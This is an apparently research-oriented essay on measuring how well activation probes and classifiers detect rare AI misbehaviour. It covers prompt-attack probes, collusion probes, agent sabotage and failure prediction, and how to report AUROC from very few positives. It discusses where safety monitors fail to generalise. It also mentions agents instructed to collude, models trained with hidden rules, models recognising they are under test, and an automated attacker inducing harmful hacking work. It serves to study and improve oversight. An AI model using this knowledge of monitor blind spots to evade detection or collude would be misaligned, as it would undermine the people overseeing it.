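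These percentages depend on the cut-off. Llama's is 14% at a cut-off of 0.3 and 56% at 0.7. Eight of Llama's 14 shortcuts were active about as often on benign prompts as on malicious ones, so a simple check of how well they separate the classes would have raised doubts. The other six separated the classes well in the full data, but one of them kept only 3% of its weight when a single dataset was left out.

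A feature can have low retention without being a shortcut. If only one dataset contains attacks through software tools, a feature that really detects such attacks will lose its weight when that dataset is missing. A shortcut that many datasets share, such as prompt length, can also have high retention. The measure would be especially hard to interpret in the spread case, where removing a repository with a positive removes a quarter of all positives and could change even a good feature's weight considerably.

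Removing the 14 shortcut features and retraining only lowered the average AUROC on held-out mixed datasets from 0.867 to 0.866, apparently because other features carried much the same information. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that these features cause the gap.

Fomin also tried seven standard remedies, none of which helped much:

| Remedy | Change in held-out accuracy, in points |
|---|---|
| Training against a second classifier that tries to name the dataset | +0.4 |
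| Removing the 16 directions that best identify datasets | −1.75 |
| Giving prompts from small datasets more weight (two versions) | −1.0 and −0.5 |
| Balancing attack categories | −0.8 |
| Balancing classes | 0.0 or −0.1 |
| Setting shortcut features to zero (Gemma only) | +0.7 |

The second row is the most informative. Removing 16 random directions had almost no effect (−0.02 points), but removing the directions that identify datasets raised accuracy by 21.4 points on one set of email injections and lowered it by 34.4 points on InjecAgent. Information about source and malice evidently overlaps in the activations, so removing one damages the other. This overlap is hard to avoid when each dataset contains only one class, because a prompt's source then determines its label.

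### A larger collection and five kinds of probe

David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, studied how typing errors affect prompt-attack probes and also tested the probes on whole datasets held out from training. Their 168,440 prompts come from 29 datasets, of which seven contain both malicious and benign prompts, nine contain only malicious prompts and 13 contain only benign ones. Four of the five probes combine several tokens. The fifth, a linear probe, reads the final token of the user's message in Llama 3.1 8B and had an AUROC of 0.998 in ordinary cross-validation.

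| Probe | Pooled AUROC, 7 mixed datasets | Mean fold AUROC, 7 mixed datasets (standard deviation) | Accuracy, all 29 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, final token | 0.796 | 0.814 (0.164) | 77.5% |
| Linear, average of last 16 tokens | 0.845 | 0.863 (0.127) | 80.0% |
| Small neural network, all tokens | 0.747 | 0.844 (0.131) | 79.8% |
| Attention, all tokens | 0.810 | 0.918 (0.057) | 81.0% |
| Maximum, all tokens | 0.839 | 0.879 (0.084) | 82.1% |

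The best probe depends on the measure. The attention probe has the highest mean fold AUROC, the 16-token average has the highest pooled AUROC, and the probe that takes maxima has the highest accuracy. The neural network's pooled AUROC is almost 0.10 below its mean fold AUROC. David and colleagues attribute this gap to scores being on different scales in different folds.

Accuracy varied widely between held-out datasets, with a standard deviation of 0.25 to 0.30 depending on the probe. David and colleagues contrast this with 0.01 in ordinary cross-validation, but that figure is for AUROC and is in percentage points, so it equals 0.0001 on the scale from 0 to 1. The standard deviation of the linear probe's AUROC rose from 0.0001 across random folds to 0.164 across held-out datasets. Some increase is expected, because five random folds of 33,690 prompts resemble each other far more than 29 datasets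 from different sources do.

The linear probe's mean AUROC across seven folds was 0.814, with a standard deviation of 0.164 and so a standard error of about 0.06. If the folds are treated as independent, the 95% interval runs from about 0.66 to 0.97. The test therefore shows that the probe does worse on new datasets, but it doesn't measure the drop precisely. On one benign dataset of conversations with tool use, all five probes wrongly flagged more than 97% of the cases.

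The loss is much larger when false alarms must be rare. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the linear probe caught 97.4% of malicious prompts in ordinary cross-validation, but an average of only 38.9% when each of the seven mixed datasets was held out. The 38.9% figure relies on resetting the threshold for each held-out dataset, which requires labelled cases that a new user might not have.

Appending a fixed text of about 30 tokens to the prompt and reading the activations at its end helped, unlike the seven earlier remedies. This raised the linear probe's accuracy to 81.5% and its true-positive rate at 1% false positives to 47.2%. David and colleagues suggest that the fixed text makes the activations less sensitive to differences in the text before it.

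The two studies are not independent evidence, because they share an author, a model and a layer, and the larger collection includes all 18 of the earlier datasets. Their pooled AUROCs are also not directly comparable, because the earlier study's 0.912 covers all 17 groups, including many comparisons between purely malicious and purely benign datasets, while the later study's 0.796 covers only mixed datasets.

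### Collusion probes with four prompts per scenario

When groups are very small, chance alone may produce a large spread between folds. In one experiment, researchers trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B to recognise when an agent had instructions to collude with others. They used 200 prompts from the NARCBench-Core benchmark, half with honest instructions and half with instructions to collude, and fitted a separate logistic regression at each of nine layers.

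Each scenario, such as a decision by a medical ethics committee, had four prompts, two positive and two negative. A held-out scenario therefore had only four positive-negative pairs, so without ties its AUROC could only be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. In the best layer, the AUROC was 0.656 with ordinary folds (95% interval 0.576 to 0.729). With scenarios held out, it averaged 0.625, with a standard deviation of 0.329 between scenarios.

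The standard deviation of 0.329 across scenarios is not evidence that the probe works in some and fails in others, because random scores would produce almost the same spread. Random scores put two positives and two negatives in one of six equally likely orders, with AUROCs of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The standard deviation of these six values is 0.323.

The drop of 0.031 is also indistinguishable from noise. Over 50 scenarios, the standard error of the mean is about 0.329/√50, or 0.047, even before allowing for uncertainty in the ordinary result. The AUROC fell in eight of the nine layers, but all nine probes used the same prompts, so they are not independent tests. The ordinary AUROC also pools all 10,000 pairs, while the held-out average uses only the 200 pairs within scenarios, and that difference alone could produce a drop.

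The held-out result may still be better than chance. The best of the nine layers has a mean of 0.625, about 2.7 standard errors above 0.5, though selecting the best layer weakens this evidence. The weakest layer, at 0.550, is only about one standard error above 0.5.

A baseline that used only the words of the instructions clearly separated the two conditions, even after the researchers removed the agents' names and cut all prompts to the same length. The most useful words named the option that colluding agents were told to favour. A higher AUROC from the probes would therefore not have shown that they could detect collusion, because they might have picked up the same words. The labels are also based on the agents' instructions, and some agents told to collude may not have done so.

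### How the choice of group changes the result

Holding out one group is a weak test of generalisation if a very similar group remains in the training data. *GRADE* (Zhao, 2026) predicted failure in 3,114 agent runs from six corpora: three of coding tasks, two of customer-service tasks with databases, and one of web tasks. The classifier was a logistic regression on measures of run size and of how each step depends on earlier ones.

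Zhao first trained and tested a classifier within each corpus, using five-fold cross-validation. For the second test, Zhao trained it on the other five corpora, and for the third, only on corpora from other task families.

| Test corpus | Same corpus | Corpus held out | Whole family held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym (coding) | 0.804 | 0.590 | 0.343 |
| SWE-agent (coding) | 0.713 | 0.691 | 0.633 |
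| OpenHands (coding) | 0.695 | 0.696 | 0.698 |
| tau-bench (database) | 0.665 | 0.553 | 0.518 |
| tau2-bench (database) | 0.706 | 0.663 | 0.548 |
| AgentRewardBench (web) | 0.756 | 0.643 | same as corpus held out |

The classifier was useful on SWE-Gym when trained within that corpus, but misleading when trained on other corpora. Its AUROC was then 0.343, meaning that it usually ranked successful runs as more likely to fail than failed runs. The relation between run size and failure is apparently reversed in SWE-Gym compared with the other corpora. With run size as the only predictor, the AUROC on SWE-Gym was 0.663 when the classifier trained within the corpus and 0.359 when it trained on the others.

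In the customer-service corpora, training on a related group could hide a failure to generalise. Run size alone reached 0.723 on tau2-bench when only that corpus was held out, but 0.291 when tau-bench, an earlier version of the same benchmark, was also left out of the training data. The higher score depended on that earlier version, so it does not show generalisation to a new corpus.

Zhao cautions that withholding a family also shrinks the training set, which for SWE-Gym fell from 2,738 runs to 1,538. No control separates the effect of fewer runs from the effect of less similar runs. However, the classifier has only eight inputs, and too little data would normally push its AUROC towards 0.5, so a drop to 0.343 is more consistent with a relation that reverses. The results also depend on the classifier. With a spline for each input, the AUROC was below 0.5 on three of the six corpora even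 when only one corpus was held out.

Fomin found a similar effect with categories of attack. The probe's accuracy on the two datasets of direct harmful requests was 71.1% when each was held out alone, but 44.6% when both were held out together. Holding out a wider group doesn't always make the test harder. On one dataset of email injections, accuracy rose by 9.9 points when the other datasets of hidden instructions were also held out, perhaps because the probe had learned a misleading pattern from them.

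### Code repositories as groups

A published test that used code repositories as the groups found a much smaller drop. *Reliable Mining of Heterogeneous AI Coding-Agent Data* covers 71,677 pull requests (proposed changes to a repository) from six coding agents in 6,673 repositories. The classifiers predicted whether a pull request would be merged, and 68% of them were. Their inputs included the size of the change, the agent and the repository's earlier activity, but not a language model's activations.

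The researchers split the repositories into several folds instead of holding out one at a time. No repository appeared in both training and test data. They also tested on later pull requests and on agents absent from the training data. The table gives AUROCs for gradient boosting, a method that combines many decision trees.

| Test | All features | Features known when the pull request opens |
|---|---|---|
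| Ordinary folds | 0.832 | 0.741 |
| New repositories | 0.807 | 0.710 |
| Later pull requests | 0.801 | 0.641 |
| New agent, mean of six | 0.704 | not tested |

The drop of 0.025 to 0.031 on new repositories may be small because the features reveal little about which repository a pull request belongs to. The only feature that describes the repository itself is its number of earlier pull requests. The training data also came from thousands of repositories, so a few unusual ones are less likely to skew the classifier. A probe's performance could drop more, because the model has read the project's code and its activations usually contain far more information about the repository.

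Holding out agents had a larger effect, and the results varied much more. The AUROC was about 0.80 for Google Jules and GitHub Copilot, 0.66 for Claude Code and 0.422 for OpenAI's Codex. Codex supplied half of all pull requests, so holding it out also halved the training data, and its pull requests were merged far more often than those of other agents. Part of the average drop occurs because differences in merge rate between agents can't raise the AUROC when the test covers only one agent. Scoring every pull request by its agent's merge rate would give an AUROC of about 0.68 over the whole dataset, but 0.5 within any one agent.

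This study covers about 48,000 merged pull requests, so its scale is very different from that of a test with four positives. Smaller studies are closer in size but address other questions. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) trained probes on only one to ten real positives, so the shortage was in the training data rather than the test data. Adding artificial positives written by a language model helped most when they tripled the number of positives. Performance fell when they increased the number ten or twenty times, possibly because the probes learned that model's writing style.

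*The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (2026) compared six coding runs in a "lean" condition with six in a "code bloat" condition, using AUROC to measure how well several statistics separated the two conditions. With groups of six, a random score would give a perfect AUROC with probability 1 in 924, and the lower bound on a perfect AUROC would be 0.61 without assumptions about the ROC curve. None of these studies reports a perfect AUROC from about four positives in a handful of repositories, so the example with 12 repositories remains constructed.

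### How large and how variable the drop is

Results can change with the split even when the held-out groups are of the same kind. Hinduja, Kaur and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Beyond the Fold* for classifiers that recognise facial muscle movements in video. They randomly divided the people in one dataset into three groups, repeated this four times, and always tested on people absent from training.

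The AUROC ranged from 0.92 to 0.94 across folds for a movement present in about half of the test cases, and from 0.81 to 0.92 for one present in 3 to 6% of cases, similar to the 3.3% in the constructed example. F1 for the rare movement varied even more, from 0.10 to 0.32.

Hinduja and colleagues use these differences to calculate a margin of error of ±0.065 for the average F1, and compare it with published improvements of 0.01 or 0.02. The margin probably overstates the uncertainty of a complete cross-validation, because it describes a single fold and averaging three folds removes some of the noise. They recommend holding out whole datasets partly because that leaves no random split to choose. But with few datasets, the result still depends on which ones were available.

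The drop from ordinary to held-out-group testing was about zero for one corpus of coding runs, 0.03 for new repositories, and 0.08 to 0.18 for linear probes on new prompt datasets. On SWE-Gym it was 0.21 or 0.46, depending on whether related corpora stayed in the training data. These studies differ too much in their groups, features and ways of combining folds to give a typical drop that a reader could subtract from a perfect AUROC.

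A drop of this size could easily go unnoticed with four positives. Suppose a probe is almost perfect on familiar repositories but has a true AUROC of 0.85 within each new one, with an ROC curve of the form $\text{TPR}=\text{FPR}^t$. In the spread case, if the four informative folds are independent, the mean of their AUROCs has a standard error of about 0.13, nearly as large as the drop. About 15% of the time, all four folds would have an AUROC of 1.0, and the test would show no drop.

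## How to report and read a result from four positives

A test with four positives can miss a large drop in performance, so readers need more than the AUROC to judge how much evidence a perfect result provides. The additional details fit in a short paragraph, but published papers often omit them.

### What the report should contain

A report on a handful of positives should give:

- the number of positives and negatives in each repository
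- the rank of every positive among all the scores
- the number of folds with a defined AUROC, and how the researcher combined the folds
- the unit that the researcher resampled or shuffled, such as single runs or whole repositories
- every classifier, layer, feature set and threshold that the researcher tried before the final analysis
- the AUROC of simple baselines, such as run length
- a lower bound that stays informative when the measured AUROC is 1.0

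The ranks of the positives take up less space than an ROC curve and contain the same information. In the constructed example of 120 runs, ranks of 1, 2, 3 and 33 would mean that 29 negatives outscored the last positive. A reader can then calculate that the AUROC is 1 − 29/464, or 0.94, and see that it falls short of 1 only because of the positive ranked 33rd.

A within-group AUROC uses only the groups that contain both positives and negatives, and these can be much fewer than the groups in the dataset. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026), which uses probes to look for the moment when a recruited AI agent gives in, reports both counts. One of its datasets has 1,874 calls in 109 groups, but only 15 groups, with 455 calls, contain both positives and negatives.

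Readers also need to know how a study handled undefined AUROCs. *Decomposition of Evidence, Contradiction, and Fragility in Perturbation Responses* (2026) leaves them missing instead of replacing them with the chance value of 0.5. In the spread case, replacing the eight undefined AUROCs with 0.5 would lower the mean from 1.0 to 0.67. The paper also states that its bootstrap resamples whole models, not single model-image pairs, so readers know what kind of variation its intervals cover.

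Papers on software defect prediction, a neighbouring field, often omit such details. In *An audit of machine learning experiments on software defect prediction*, Destefanis, Yousefi and colleagues (2026) checked a random sample of 101 papers from 2019 to 2023 and found 427 issues. The median was four per paper, and only one paper had none.

| Issue | Papers |
|---|---|
| No link to the code | 82 |
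| No measure of how much the results vary | 59 |
| No benchmark to show that the classifier beats guessing | 43 |
| No clear test on unseen data | 31 |
| Several significance tests without a correction | 18 |

Some of the 427 issues don't make a result doubtful, such as the 50 that were articles behind a paywall. The audit covered defect prediction, not probes, so it is only indirect evidence about AI safety research. Its standard is also too lenient for tiny samples in one respect. It accepts AUROC as a built-in comparison with guessing, because random scores give an AUROC of 0.5 on average. With four positives, the AUROC of random scores varies so widely around 0.5 that this average is little help.

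### Two model reports

"AUROC 1.00 (95% CI 1.00 to 1.00)" would describe both versions of the constructed example, as well as a test with 400 positives from 100 repositories. The interval has zero width because the usual formulas and the bootstrap both fail at a perfect score, but a reader could easily mistake this for high precision.

A more useful report on the spread case might read as follows. The whole example is invented, including the baseline and shuffling results.

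> The test contained 120 runs, ten from each of 12 repositories; four repositories had one positive each and the other eight had none. We held out one repository at a time, so AUROC was defined only in the four folds with a positive. The positives ranked 1st to 4th of all 120 held-out scores (pooled AUROC 1.0). We fixed the layer and settings in advance and tested no other classifier. Run length alone gave an AUROC of 0.70. When we shuffled labels within repositories and retrained, 4 of 999 shuffles also reached a pooled AUROC of 1.0 (p = 0.005). Without assumptions about the ROC curve, the lower 95% bound on the true AUROC is about 0.47.

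The counts show that the positives came from four projects, so they are probably four separate events. The number of folds with a defined AUROC shows that two thirds of the folds tested only negatives. The ranks in the pooled list show that the probes from different folds gave comparable scores. If the scores weren't comparable, the pooled AUROC could be much lower even with a perfect ranking within each fold.

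The researchers tested only one classifier, so they did not pick the best result from several. With four positives, a score unrelated to the label reaches an AUROC of 0.70 or more roughly 9% of the time, so the run-length result neither establishes a length shortcut nor rules one out. The shuffling result makes it unlikely that the probe only recognised repositories. The shuffling test required training about 12,000 probes, which is feasible because linear probes take little compute to train. The bound of 0.47 is approximate because the calculation assumes independence, which cross-validation violates.

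In the single-repository case, the report has to be more modest:

> All four positive runs came from one of the 12 repositories. That repository also had six negatives, and the other 11 had 110 in total. We tested one probe, built from other data and fixed in advance, because holding out this repository would leave no positives to train on. The positives ranked 1st to 4th of 120 (AUROC 1.0), and the repository's six negatives ranked 5th to 10th. Scoring each run only by whether it came from this repository gives an AUROC of 0.97. Within the repository, a random order would rank all four positives above the six negatives once in 210 tries on average. The lower 95% bound on the AUROC is 0.47 for further runs in this repository and 0.05 for other repositories.

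The opening sentence is a warning that the four positives may amount to one event. The reason for the missing leave-one-repository-out test comes next, because readers might otherwise suspect that the researchers ran the test and disliked the result.

The most revealing detail is that the repository's six negatives rank directly behind the positives. If the score were unrelated to the repository, this would happen about once in three billion tries, so the score must respond to something the repository's runs have in common. That could explain much of the result, since the repository alone gives an AUROC of 0.97.

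The main evidence about the behaviour itself is therefore the order of the ten runs within the repository, and one chance in 210 is a fair measure of its strength. The two bounds show that the test supports a modest claim about this project but provides almost no support for a claim about other projects.

### From a good ranking to useful alarms

Someone who uses the classifier as a monitor needs to know what share of its alarms are right. This share, called precision or positive predictive value, also depends on how common the behaviour is:

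$$\text{precision}=\frac{s\,\pi}{s\,\pi+f\,(1-\pi)}$$

Here $s$ is the sensitivity, $f$ is the false-alarm rate and $\pi$ is the share of cases that are positive. AUROC doesn't depend on $\pi$ or on the choice of threshold.

If none of the 116 negatives triggers an alarm, the false-alarm rate may still be above zero. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, an article on drug safety, gives a rule of thumb that when none of $n$ patients has a side effect, the upper 95% limit on its rate is about $3/n$. For 116 negatives this gives 2.6%, close to the exact limit of 2.5%. When the classifier detects all four positives, the corresponding lower limit on sensitivity is 47%.

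Suppose the monitor checks 100,000 runs and one in 1,000 is positive. At these limits, it would catch 47 of the 100 positives and raise about 2,600 false alarms, so only about 2% of its alarms would be right. The limits are pessimistic, and the test result is also compatible with a monitor that makes no errors, so the precision could be anywhere between about 2% and 100%. With sensitivity still at its lower limit, a researcher would need to test about 6,400 negatives without a false alarm to show that at least half of the alarms would be right.

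Choosing the threshold after seeing the scores weakens the evidence for these limits. With a threshold fixed in advance, a classifier whose true rates equal both limits would catch all four positives 5% of the time and avoid all false alarms 5% of the time. It would do both only once in 400 tests. A researcher who has seen the scores can use any threshold that separates the positives from the negatives. If the ROC curve has the form $\text{TPR}=\text{FPR}^t$ and passes through the same two rates, such a threshold would exist about 2% of the time, or nearly eight times as often.

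In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) set their probe's threshold on separate validation data so that it flagged at most 5% of harmless agent transcripts. The probe detected 93.1% of the harmful passages in the test data, compared with 72.7% for a language model that read the text. If one case in 1,000 were harmful, only about 2% of alarms would be correct at these rates. However, the harmless transcripts were deliberately challenging, so ordinary use should cause fewer false alarms.

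Medical imaging has the same problem. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition to find early signs of cancer in images of the oesophagus. One team had an AUROC of 0.99 in cross-validation but a positive predictive value of 0.235, so about three in four alarms were false. The team suspected that some of its extra training images overlapped with the competition's, which could have inflated both figures.

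### Different, equivalent or inconclusive

Researchers who compare two classifiers on a small test may wrongly treat any difference as real, or treat the lack of a significant difference as proof that the classifiers are equally good. A clinical study from November 2026 uses a simple rule to avoid both mistakes.

Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better*, tested whether a language model predicts deaths after hospital discharge better when its prompt includes five similar patients. They called two methods different if the 95% interval for the difference in AUROC excluded zero, and equivalent if the whole interval lay within ±0.03. Otherwise, the result was inconclusive. The table applies this rule to three of their comparisons and to one from the constructed example.

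| Comparison | Difference in AUROC (95% interval) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Similar patients minus random patients | +0.006 (−0.006 to 0.018) | Equivalent |
| Similar patients minus no examples | −0.034 (−0.045 to −0.024) | Different |
| Probe on the model's activations minus the model's own answer | +0.011 (0.004 to 0.017) | Different and equivalent |
| Constructed: perfect classifier minus one that ranks a positive in the middle of the negatives | +0.125 (0 to 0.375) | Inconclusive |

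A difference can be real but too small to matter, as in the third row. The observed difference in the constructed comparison is over 11 times the probe's, but the comparison is inconclusive. The constructed test set has four positives, compared with 912 deaths in the clinical one.

The rule works only with a sound interval. When two classifiers both score perfectly, the paired bootstrap gives an interval of 0 to 0 for their difference, and applying the rule would wrongly lead us to call them equivalent. The comparison is inconclusive, because either classifier could have a true AUROC as low as 0.47.

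Researchers must also choose the margin before they see the results. Zhan and colleagues chose theirs after seeing development results for three of the 11 cancers they studied, but before running the model on the test set. They froze the analysis plan before comparing the model's stored scores with the outcomes. They disclose this order of events, so readers can judge how much freedom they had.

### Where to look for more evidence

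Adding positives improves the AUROC estimate far more than adding negatives. According to *ROC Analysis for Evaluating Translation Quality Estimation Systems* (2026), which draws on Hanley and McNeil, the variance of a measured AUROC is roughly proportional to $1/n_+ + 1/n_-$. In the constructed example, doubling the negatives to 232 reduces this sum by 2%, while adding one positive reduces it by 19%. More negatives are still worth collecting for a monitor because they are usually easy to collect and are the only way to lower the limit on the false-alarm rate.

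Researchers should look for positives in new repositories before adding runs in the old ones. In the single-repository case, more positives from the same project would leave the lower bound for other projects at 0.05, while one perfectly ranked positive from each of ten new projects would raise it to 0.76. Finding positives in new projects is slower. Four of the old project's ten runs were positive, so another 100 runs there would probably yield dozens more, but if only one project in 12 shows the behaviour, a researcher would have to search about 12 new projects to find another that does. Searching new projects also measures how widespread the behaviour is.

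Before testing on new positives, the researcher should freeze the classifier and its threshold. The earlier search then can't inflate the new result, because even if a feature was selected by luck from 131,072 candidates, the selection isn't repeated on the new data. Ten new positives are enough to expose a poor classifier. One that catches half of all positives has a 99.9% chance of missing at least one of the ten, and one that catches 80% has an 89% chance.

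The cancer-imaging competition shows why it matters to test a classifier on separate data. One team's AUROC averaged 0.946 in cross-validation but was 0.771 on a separate set. At the threshold that caught 90% of the positives in that set, 1.1% of the flagged images were positive, compared with 1.0% if every image had been flagged.

### Inducing positives artificially

When natural positives are too rare, researchers can produce more by instructing, pressuring or training a model to misbehave. Alfano and colleagues built an automated attacker that gets a model to do harmful hacking tasks, and it succeeded on 84 of 100 objectives within 256 queries each. Because the model sometimes refused or did harmless work, they labelled each passage by what it contained rather than by the attacker's goal.

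Such positives may differ from natural ones in ways that a classifier can exploit. Many of the attacker's sessions took place in simulated environments, where a language model made up the software tools' responses. In a long session, those responses could contradict earlier events. If all positives came from simulations and all negatives from real work, a probe could reach a perfect AUROC by recognising the simulation.

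Induced behaviour can also have a different cause. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that current tests lack clear examples of strategic deception, in which a model acts to make someone believe something false. A model that gives a false answer after a prompt may be playing a role, following what it takes to be an instruction, or giving a response it learned in training. The prompt may even have changed what the model treats as true. For example, Gemini models told that they were Qwen, a different model, kept to that identity so firmly that their false answers may not have been lies.

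Smith and colleagues also asked Google's models whether they would expect to see various prompts in real use. All but one found most groups of prompts from MASK, a widely used honesty test, much less plausible than prompts from real users. When asked who would write such prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed an AI safety researcher. A probe that separates these cases from ordinary conversations might therefore detect that the model is in a test. But the question itself could have prompted these answers, so they don't establish that the models had noticed anything during the test.

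Training a model to misbehave avoids some problems of prompting but introduces others. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 small models that other researchers had trained to follow hidden decision rules. The models' chat quality had fallen to 86% of the original model's. Their reasoning scored 0.47 on a scale where 1 means a judge can't tell it from the original's. Retraining them on pairs of better and worse answers repaired much of the damage.

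The training method also affected what interpretability tools could find. In another collection of 19 models, a tool that translates activations into words revealed the implanted behaviour more often in models that kept more general knowledge (correlation 0.76). Results from one set of trained models may therefore not apply to models that misbehave for other reasons, or even to models given the same behaviour by another method.

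Matched negatives can control for some of these differences. If a researcher prompts or trains a model to misbehave, the negatives should include runs in which the same model behaves well under similar conditions. It is safest to train on induced positives and keep every natural one for testing. The four natural positives in the constructed example would then all count as independent test cases, and the bound of 0.47 would apply without the complications of cross-validation. If the classifier failed on them, that would show that the induced cases had not taught the classifier to detect the real behaviour.

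### Exclude the result, or publish the cases

Some researchers would not report an AUROC from four positives. *Rethinking How We Evaluate Methodological Progress in Health AI* (2026) uses an upper bound on the standard error, $1/(2\sqrt{N})$, where $N$ is the size of the smaller class, to decide which prediction tasks are large enough to evaluate. Its thresholds of 40 and 150 cases correspond to bounds of 0.079 and 0.041. For four positives the bound is 0.25, which is half the distance between an AUROC of 0.5 (chance) and 1 (perfect). *ROC Analysis for Evaluating Translation Quality Estimation Systems* suggests a minimum of roughly 50 cases per class.

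*Position* (Berger, Prakah-Asante and colleagues, 2026), a paper on models that read electrocardiograms, recommends excluding diagnoses with too few test cases. When Berger and colleagues dropped four diagnoses with fewer than ten positives each from one benchmark, a different method came first. For a diagnosis with a single positive, one method had an AUROC of 0.97 with a bootstrap interval of 0.96 to 0.98. The interval was narrow because every usable resample contained the same positive. For a diagnosis with three positives, another method's interval ran from 0.10 to 0.91. The paper also recommends bootstrap intervals, but they would not have warned readers about the diagnosis with a single positive.

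Publishing small studies can also mislead people who later combine them. *The Impact of Study Size on Meta-analyses* notes that small studies tend to report larger effects, partly because journals and authors favour striking results. *Targeting Next Generations to Change the Common Practice of Underpowered Research* warns that pooling such studies can make an estimate less accurate.

A hypothetical example shows how strong this effect could be for perfect AUROCs. Suppose 20 teams each test a classifier on four positives, and its true AUROC is 0.80 because it ranks 80% of positives above every negative and the rest below every negative. About eight teams will measure 1.0. If only those eight publish, readers will see 32 positives without an error and calculate a lower bound of 0.91 on the AUROC, well above the true 0.80. Readers would see about 16 of the 80 positives ranked below every negative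 if all 20 teams published.

The calculation is a stronger argument against selective publication than against small studies. *COVID-19*, an article on underpowered medical trials, defends such trials because they add to a larger body of evidence that reviewers can later combine. Medicine also has an established format, the case report, for describing just one or a few patients. *The value of case reports* recommends using these reports to raise questions and plan larger studies, not to establish that a treatment works, and encourages authors to publish negative outcomes too.

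A case series suits rare misbehaviour by AI systems better than leaving it out of the benchmark. A benchmark with dozens of other diagnoses loses little by omitting a rare one, but four natural cases of sabotage may be all that anyone has. The case series would describe what the agent did in each run and give the run's rank, but would not put the AUROC in the title or use it to declare one method better than another. Researchers should share the transcripts and activations where security and privacy permit. If ten teams each shared four cases, another researcher could test one frozen classifier on 40 positives from at least ten projects. The teams would need to decide to publish before they knew how their own classifiers performed.
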